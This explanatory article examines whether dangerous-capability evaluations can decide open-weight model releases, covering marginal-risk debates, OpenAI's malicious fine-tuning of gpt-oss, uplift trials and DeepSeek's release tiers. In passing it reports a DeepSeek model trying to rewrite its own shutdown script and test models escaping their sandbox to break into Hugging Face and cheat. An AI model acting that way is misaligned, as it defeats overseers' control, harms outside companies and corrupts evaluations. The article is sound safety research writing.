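# Are dangerous-capability evaluations mature enough to decide whether frontier model weights are released?

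## What would it mean for evaluations to decide whether model weights are released?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can seriously help someone cause grave harm, such as by building a biological weapon or attacking the computers that run a power grid. Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models often run these tests before a release. Some developers and governments want the results to decide whether the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, become public. Under such a rule, which may be called evaluation-gated release, a developer publishes the weights only if the results meet a condition fixed beforehand.

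### What publication changes

A language model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate a reply to a prompt. Training adjusts them over a vast number of examples, so they hold what the model has learned. Most users never handle the weights. They use the model through a website, or connect their own software to the company's servers through an API (application programming interface), and receive only the replies. The company can filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts, and repair or withdraw the model at any time.

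Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) identify five distinctive properties of such models: more people get access, users can alter the model more freely, they can run it without sending data to anyone, the developer cannot withdraw it after release, and nobody can reliably monitor its use. Several of these properties are also reasons to want open models. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, and a researcher can study the model's inner workings, which an API seldom allows.

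Most of the safety problems with released weights come from users' freedom to alter the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and on a company's servers filters back up the refusals. A downloaded model has only the refusals, and fine-tuning (training the model a little further on new examples) can remove them. A small number of harmful examples is enough, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The model itself can write those examples. One skilled person can then post the altered copy for everyone else, although the cost of the hardware needed to run the largest models keeps some attackers out.

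A developer that regrets releasing a model's weights can ask hosting sites to delete the files, but people who have already downloaded them can keep their copies and pass them on. Releasing a corrected version doesn't solve the problem either. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that nobody has to install it, and that someone intent on misuse has good reason to keep the flawed one. By contrast, a developer that withholds weights can still release them later.

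### The decision and its two errors

Suppose a developer has finished a model and worries that it could help someone make biological weapons. The developer must first specify the threat, for instance that a person with modest training in biology could use the model to produce a known pathogen. Testers then measure how much the model helps with the steps that would otherwise stop such a person. Because attackers can retrain released weights, testers must measure what the model can do after they have removed its refusals and trained it for the task. The developer compares the result with a standard, then releases the weights, delays their release, or withholds them.

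Tse and colleagues sort release decisions into coloured zones. In the green zone, the developer may release the model in full because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for maliciously fine-tuned versions. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or to vetted users, or offers it through an API while considering whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, it suspends the release. Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 went through a process similar to the yellow zone's. Vetted security partners first tried the model in controlled settings, then the company widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

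The tests may clear a dangerous model, perhaps because the testers did not draw out its full capabilities, or block a harmless one, because a high test score did not mean much in a real laboratory. A stricter threshold makes the first mistake rarer but the second more common, so reducing both requires better tests.

A developer that wrongly holds a model back can still release it later, but nobody can undo a wrong release. This is the main argument for caution, and it is why Tse and colleagues would set the thresholds lower for open weights than for models behind an API. However, delay leaves security teams without a tool they could have adapted and academics without a model they could have examined, and it lets a few large companies keep more of the market. Delay may also achieve little if others catch up. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*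 (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months.

### A fixed line or a comparison

The standard can take two forms. An absolute capability threshold is a fixed level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold the model, regardless of what else is available. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models, the internet and other tools already make possible. A model can fail one standard and pass the other. For example, a model that can guide a novice through making a toxin may well exceed an absolute threshold, but its marginal risk could be close to nil if an equally helpful model is already free to download.

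Companies have practical reasons to prefer the comparison. Catastrophes are rare and there is little data for estimating their probability, so it is easier to judge whether one model is more dangerous than another than to say how dangerous either is. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that, of the thirteen AI organisations that had published safety policies by October 2025, at least six referred to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta's policy required especially strong evidence against release, because a model reached the "critical" level only if the feared scenario would not occur without that particular model.

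Kapoor and colleagues gave the comparison its most careful form. Their framework borrows from threat modelling in computer security, and an analyst applies it to one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Criminals sent fraudulent emails long before chatbots.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters and laws.
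4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences. The comparison may be with the present situation or with a release through an API, whose safeguards also fail at times.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new, including with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four of the seven, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, had no evidence for the fourth step. The biological weapons study found that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was on the public internet, so the finding did not establish an added risk. Such a gap does not mean the models are safe, and Kapoor and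 colleagues caution that it does not make a study wrong either.

They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from tools that automatically find software flaws to be low, assuming defenders would keep better access to them than attackers. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images made of real people without their consent to be considerable, because open image models had already been used to make large numbers of them and anyone could get round the guardrails. So the framework does not always favour release. However, the judgment about software flaws dates from February 2024 and is no guide to the models of late 2026.

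The people who designed this analysis did not think it could decide a release. Some of them worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. The analysis provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness or the downsides of not releasing, and it cannot deal with dangers that nobody has yet thought of. A developer who wanted to use it as a strict gate would have to add methods for both, and decide in advance what to do if the evidence at the fourth step is missing.

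### The moving baseline

A more basic objection to marginal risk is that its baseline keeps moving. A rule might let each new open-weight model exceed the best existing one by 5% on some agreed measure of dangerous ability. If today's best model scores 100, the next could score 105, and the one after that 110.25. After ten releases the score could reach 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163, without anyone breaking the rule. A fixed threshold of 130 would have stopped the sixth release, which would score about 134. Real evaluations have no scale precise enough to define a 5% increase, and harm may not grow in proportion to ability, but any rule that permits a small increase over the latest model will let those increases compound.

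*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the objection to open weights and calls a comparison with the last open release a "slippery slope". Williams and colleagues add that the least responsible developer sets the standard, because its release raises the baseline for all the others. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make the same complaint about OpenAI's 2025 decision to publish its gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had judged not substantially more dangerous than existing ones.

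One way to stop the compounding is to freeze the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates comparisons with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available, and asks developers to state which they are using. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two drawbacks of a frozen baseline. A developer that keeps to the standards of 2023 while its rivals do not may fall behind, and the world's dangers change for reasons unrelated to AI.

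Defenders of marginal risk can reasonably reply that if an equally capable model is already on thousands of hard drives, an attacker who cannot get the new one will use the old one, so withholding the new one gives up its benefits and prevents nothing. This reply is stronger for open weights than for most other things because nobody can recall the older model. But it depends on conditions. Williams and colleagues, writing about companies that relax their safeguards because a rival's are weak, list three: attackers must know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. They thought the first two questionable and the last unlikely to hold. The comparison is also weaker when the existing model is closed, since its owner can still filter or withdraw it.

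Even when its conditions hold, the marginal-risk argument supports releasing only models that are no more capable than those already available. It doesn't justify releasing a model that is 5% better, and such small increases compound over successive releases. A rule of strict parity would stop the level of available capability from rising, but only as long as every developer followed it. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, accepted marginal risk as a method but cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release an unsafe model.

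### GPT-2 and the proposals of 2023

OpenAI had to make a release decision before any of these standards existed. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model in four sizes, and published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters (roughly, weights). It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

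During those nine months OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse, and four outside institutions studied the model under agreements with the company. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that people had discussed misusing GPT-2, but that there was minimal evidence of anyone doing so. They could not rule out misuse by governments or skilled criminal groups, which is much harder to observe. Meanwhile, students had replicated the model. One at the Technical University of Munich decided not to publish his version, while a group at Brown University released a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible.

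The episode showed that a developer can use the smaller versions of a model to learn about the larger ones before releasing them. It also showed that a delay can quickly stop being useful once others know how to build the model. OpenAI released the final model after looking at the evidence, including the benefits people had found, and becoming confident enough to do so. But it had not announced any result that would have stopped the release, so this was not evaluation-gated release in the strict sense. Staging also depends on keeping the weights secure until they are released. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing it, and the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

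By 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation now based in London, was preparing for models whose release would carry much higher stakes. Seger and colleagues, a group led by GovAI, accepted that open-source software had done much more good than harm but doubted that the same would hold for highly capable AI. Programmers can usually repair a flaw found in ordinary software, but flaws in a model take much longer to study and often have no simple fix. Meanwhile, an attacker can switch off the model's safeguards at once.

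Seger and colleagues made five recommendations. Developers and governments should accept that some models will be too risky to publish, at least at first. A rigorous risk assessment should come before each decision and cover what the model could become after fine-tuning, so outside testers need to be able to fine-tune it before release. Developers should consider alternatives such as staged release and special access for researchers. Standards bodies should work with open-source communities to determine which components of a model are safe to share and when. Governments should enforce these measures where the stakes are high enough, because companies may not adopt them voluntarily and courts can hold a developer liable only after the harm is done. Seger and colleagues did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish. They wanted assessments to inform the decision, not determine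 it, and they named no score at which a developer must withhold a model.

Much of the disagreement since then has been about what to do when the evidence is thin. The companies and groups most committed to openness put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict it. In comments to NTIA, the software company Databricks argued for allowing open weights even at the frontier, and GitHub wrote that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions. *Beyond the binary*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), puts the burden on the developer and supports openness only when there is credible evidence that a model's risks are under control. Kapoor and colleagues are closer to the open side. They want governments to wait for proof of significant marginal risk before intervening, but they also want much better research into whether that risk exists. Tse and colleagues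 are also enthusiastic about open models but would suspend a release that crossed a red line. A few people reject the concept of marginal risk altogether. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of ten companies that each add 1% to the risk in a month and together add 10%.

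## How do developers test a model before publishing its weights?

OpenAI tested for specific dangers before publishing gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three categories of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, in the form the public would receive, was below High in all three categories.

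That result alone was not enough, because attackers can retrain a model once they have its weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier open releases for judging danger by how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Their team at OpenAI assessed gpt-oss-120b against both an absolute threshold (whether an attacker could train it up to High) and marginal risk (whether publishing it would advance what open models can do).

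### Training the model to be dangerous

The team used malicious fine-tuning, which meant training the model to be as harmful as they could make it and then testing the result. They assumed an attacker would have technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. OpenAI then used its internal training methods to make separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. It did not try this for self-improvement, where it thought the model was far from the High capability threshold and unlikely to gain much from a little extra training. OpenAI never released the altered models.

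For biology, the team gave the model expert material and trained it to search the web while it worked. In early experiments, the model lagged furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team built a training set for that skill. They compared the model's results with scientists' scores.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
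| Long-form questions | Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions about know-how that is rarely written down | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus answer) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures that scientists had used themselves | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

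Fine-tuned gpt-oss answered written questions about dangerous biology better than the experts in the comparison, but was worse than them at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below its High capability threshold, so o3 was a useful comparison. Wallace and colleagues found that fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio helped to run four more tests, on which the two models scored about the same on average.

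The comparison with open models was closer. The fine-tuned model roughly matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and was slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On the long-form questions, random variation could explain its differences from Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It clearly outscored all three on TroubleshootingBench. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them.

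OpenAI had not fine-tuned the rival models, and in most comparisons they had no web browser either. Fine-tuning and browsing would have raised the rivals' scores, so the tests exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. But the conclusion also depended on timing. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open rival, and Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the tests. According to OpenAI, those two models were advanced enough that gpt-oss no longer moved the frontier significantly. The same model could have looked riskier a few weeks earlier, because the baseline shifts as other open models are released.

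### Cybersecurity

The team's main cybersecurity test used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to recover hidden text. They trained the model on 264 challenges and kept a professional-level set for the final test. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in twelve attempts. Training raised the score by less than the margin of error and left the model three percentage points behind o3. The team also built five simulated computer networks to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack, but no model completed any of them without help.

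Wallace and colleagues offer several reasons why training helped so little. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals gained nothing. Web browsing hardly mattered because the model did not try it in 74% of cases and found useful information in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches, which earlier training had already been meant to correct.

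An attacker might simply let the model keep trying. To estimate how much that would help, the team fitted this formula to their results:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved within k attempts, p is the estimated chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. Attempts are independent when α is 1, and each further attempt adds less when α is lower. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

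### The decision and the outside review

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI then published the weights. Wallace and colleagues say that the results contributed to this decision, but that the overall judgement of risk also depends on threat models and safeguards. They warn that developers should look at absolute as well as marginal risk, because the baseline for marginal risk changes.

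OpenAI had asked outside experts to criticise the method while there was still time to change it. One group was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It read an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR made 17, and marked six as urgent.

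METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but the figures in METR's own table add up to eight. METR considered five of the six urgent recommendations fulfilled. In response to the reviewers, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, added training material closer to that test, and specified what resources it assumed an attacker would have. It adopted only two of METR's six proposals for additional evaluations.

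The urgent recommendation that remained partly unmet was METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI had published expert scores for individual tests, some of which it called "indicative thresholds", but no rule for combining them. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. As of October 2025, the thresholds were still unpublished.

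The missing rule matters because the biology results were mixed. METR noted that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, the exception being ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in laboratory procedures. Whether a model counted as High might therefore depend heavily on that one test. One outside reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it gave a safety signal no other test provided. Without knowing the thresholds, an outsider can't tell how close the model came to failing, or what result would have stopped the release.

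METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release it. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says this process did not alter its conclusions, although OpenAI made it remove a reference to differences between the draft and published papers. The review is good evidence that OpenAI improved its method in response to criticism, but weaker evidence that the model was safe to publish.

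### Meta and Google

Meta had made the best-known case for open weights a year earlier. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because many more people could examine them. He also argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold back bad actors. He thought a model should be judged by whether it helped people do more harm than they could with information quickly found through a search engine.

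Meta tested Llama 3 with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a study in which pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3. Specialists scored the plans, and the pairs with the model showed no significant advantage. In a second study, 62 Meta volunteers, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet and another with the largest Llama 3 model as well. The model made no significant difference to the performance of novices or experts.

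These studies were more useful than OpenAI's question-and-answer tests for deciding whether to release a model, because they measured what people achieved with it. But they are slow and expensive, and they measured how much Llama 3 helped when paired with the tools available in 2024. By July 2025, Zuckerberg had become more guarded, writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

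Google DeepMind did less testing on Gemma 3, a family of small open models released in March 2025. It asked the models multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and found that they had little knowledge of these subjects. Google argued that the amount of testing should depend on how capable a model is. This makes sense for a small model with little dangerous knowledge for an attacker to draw out, but it requires the developer to know roughly how capable the model is before testing it thoroughly.

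### Inkling

The models of 2026 made the question harder, especially in cybersecurity. That April, Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working attacks without human guidance. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites this as a reason not to release weights indiscriminately. The company published the post after releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

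Neither model was among the most capable in the world, so Thinking Machines mainly asked whether the models would add materially to the risk from existing open models. It also considered whether they would make an existing capability easier to use, for instance because they handle images and sound as well as text. Its internal tests covered dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, harmful requests (including some that involved using software tools), and harmful prompts in 17 languages mixed with similar-looking harmless ones.

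Four outside organisations had early access. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities related to cybersecurity and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. None found a capability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open models allowed, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models had.

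Finally, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, repeated its tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, and found no new uplift. OpenAI had also removed its model's refusals, but it then trained the model in biology and hacking, so its test covered a more determined attacker. Thinking Machines' post also gives no scores, so readers cannot check the company's claim that Inkling was comparable to other open models.

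Thinking Machines favours widening access in stages, from a monitored API to fine-tuning on its own servers and eventually to open weights, if the evidence supports each step. The company says it has not yet decided what evidence would justify a step or what change in capability should stop one, and it promises a more detailed framework.

Thinking Machines also hopes to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data. OpenAI's experience gives some reason for caution. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related material in gpt-oss's training data, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose training data had no such reduction. Thinking Machines points to newer research in which stricter filtering lowered scores on dangerous tasks while leaving other abilities intact.

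### DeepSeek's tiers

The Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote down its conditions for releasing model weights before it built the models they would apply to. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company assigns a model to a separate tier in each area. One dangerous ability can therefore place a model under the strictest conditions even if its overall ranking is unremarkable.

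| Tier | Comparison in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, safeguards, tests without server-side filters, and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

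The policy requires separate approval for hosting a model and for releasing its weights. Before any weight release, DeepSeek must test the model without the filters that protect its own service. In a Concordia AI evaluation published about a week before the policy, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). But testing without filters is milder than testing with malicious fine-tuning, because it leaves the model's trained refusals in place.

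The evaluations cover what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. Cheng Qian (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a Chinese trade-press report, adds that DeepSeek will record the severity and likelihood of each harm, the uncertainty, and both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of the release. The cumulative contribution is relevant to the worry that small increases compound. The tiers also deal with part of that worry, because an L1 release is by definition weaker than the best open model and so cannot raise the level of the best open model. An L2 release can raise that level, so the red lines have to limit the increase.

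People inside the company will determine how firm that limit is. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models. Expert judgement can take account of new kinds of attack, and it leaves no fixed number that a developer could train a model to stay just under. But it makes the policy hard for outsiders to check, much as OpenAI's unpublished thresholds did.

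At DeepSeek, an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve any L2 or L3 weight release. Its members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them, but the committee still includes people with a stake in the product. With each release, the company must publish a model card that states which risks it evaluated, summarises the results and explains the decision.

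### How common such testing is

Few open-weight releases come with testing designed for open weights. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Tests built for closed models tend to miss the risks that arise when a developer gives up control of the weights, so they proposed four evaluation practices to address those risks. One family met all four criteria, and most met none. A developer could run ordinary safety tests and still fall short, because the criteria concern the additional risks of open release.

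## How far can the test results be trusted?

A developer that has tested its model thoroughly still has to judge whether the scores reflect the danger it is worried about. Researchers use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For example, a written exam on road signs tests knowledge of the signs but is a poor measure of whether someone can drive.

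### What the tests leave out

Many AI benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) come with little evidence that they are valid. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 benchmarks by 29 experts. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only about half of the benchmark papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The review covered benchmarks of every kind, so it shows common practices in the field but doesn't prove that any particular biology test is bad.

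The closest scrutiny of biology evaluations is in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), which examined the practices of eight AI companies. The companies most often used three published benchmarks. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) the most informative, because it asks about practical problems in virology laboratories and its questions were meant to be impossible to answer by searching the internet. They compared many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to a science quiz. The third benchmark, LAB-Bench, includes ProtocolQA, which was very important in OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss. The errors that models have to find in ProtocolQA are invented. Real mistakes may look different, and an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

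None of these tests requires anyone to keep cells alive, obtain materials or equip a laboratory without attracting attention. Ho and Berg therefore treat a low score as good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score as ambiguous, because it could mean that the model would help an amateur build a weapon or only that it is good at answering questions. By June 2025, models had overtaken experts on most published biology benchmarks, so developers usually had to interpret high scores.

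Scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to skill. A model may have seen similar questions during training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that a model can solve some tests involving genetic sequences from simple statistical clues, such as sequence length.

Hacking exercises are more realistic, since real cyberattacks also take place on computers. One benchmark, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can turn each of 898 software flaws into a working attack. But *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns that such benchmarks only define what counts as capability in this area. They do not estimate the risk of real-world attacks, where targets have defenders and attackers have to avoid being caught.

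OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026, models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. A score gained this way would be worthless as a measure of the intended skill. The break-in was much better evidence of danger than any score, because the models had compromised a real company.

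### Trials with people

Uplift studies like Meta's avoid some of these problems. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over it.

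Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory, and nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded.

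The result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase in success.

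Other results suggested that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% managed to grow cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the range of uncertainty (0.74 to 2.62) included no effect.

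Any small trial of a rare event has this difficulty. Suppose that none of 50 novices succeeds at a dangerous task. If each has a probability p of succeeding, the probability that all 50 fail is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

Even if the true success rate were almost 6%, one trial in twenty would end with all 50 novices failing. At a rate of 6%, about 60 of 1,000 similar people who made the attempt would succeed. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would require a trial in which about 300 novices all failed, and lowering it to 0.1% would require about 3,000.

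It also matters why the novices failed. A better model might not help much if they lacked manual skill, but it might if they failed because of the model's bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the participants' conversations and notebooks for the cause. In the DNA task, the original analysis had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials. Many of them had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and just 29 people used the right pieces with the right method. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

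The people who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, so a repeat of the trial might well show a larger effect. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that society should not rely on inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

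AI makes a clearer difference when the work stays on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that AI made people 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. AI gave no advantage on one virology design task, possibly because everyone had received the key scientific paper and didn't need help finding it.

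The UK government's AI Security Institute commissioned a randomised cybersecurity trial from RAND. In the trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to carry out three attacks from start to finish. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The trial ended in January 2026, before the jump in AI hacking ability that Anthropic reported that April. The model also refused some requests from half of the participants with AI, which slowed them down. Attackers who had removed the refusals from an open-weight model would not face that delay.

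Trials like these rarely fit a release schedule. In a personal post for METR (2026), one of the people who ran the Active Site trial writes that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The writer proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. If a trial finds a danger, the company can tighten its safeguards. As the writer acknowledges, this only works for releases that a company can reverse, which excludes open weights.

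### What testers fail to draw out

A test shows what the testers managed to get from a model, and someone else may get more. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. Users will improve with practice, and other developers may spend months building tools around a model after its release. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

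FAR.AI, the organisation that later tested Inkling, has measured how much danger a model's refusals conceal. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the share of hazardous-knowledge questions a model answers correctly by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. For example, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly but complies with 10% of the requests scores 0.06. If someone removed its refusals and it then complied with every request, it would score 0.60. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.54.

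Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widened with model size in two families of open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. This is probably because larger models know more, so their refusals hide more knowledge. Both families are now old, and the knowledge questions come from WMDP, the benchmark that Ho and Berg compared to a quiz. Dombrowski and colleagues used it because they knew of no benchmark that paired realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could be a security risk.

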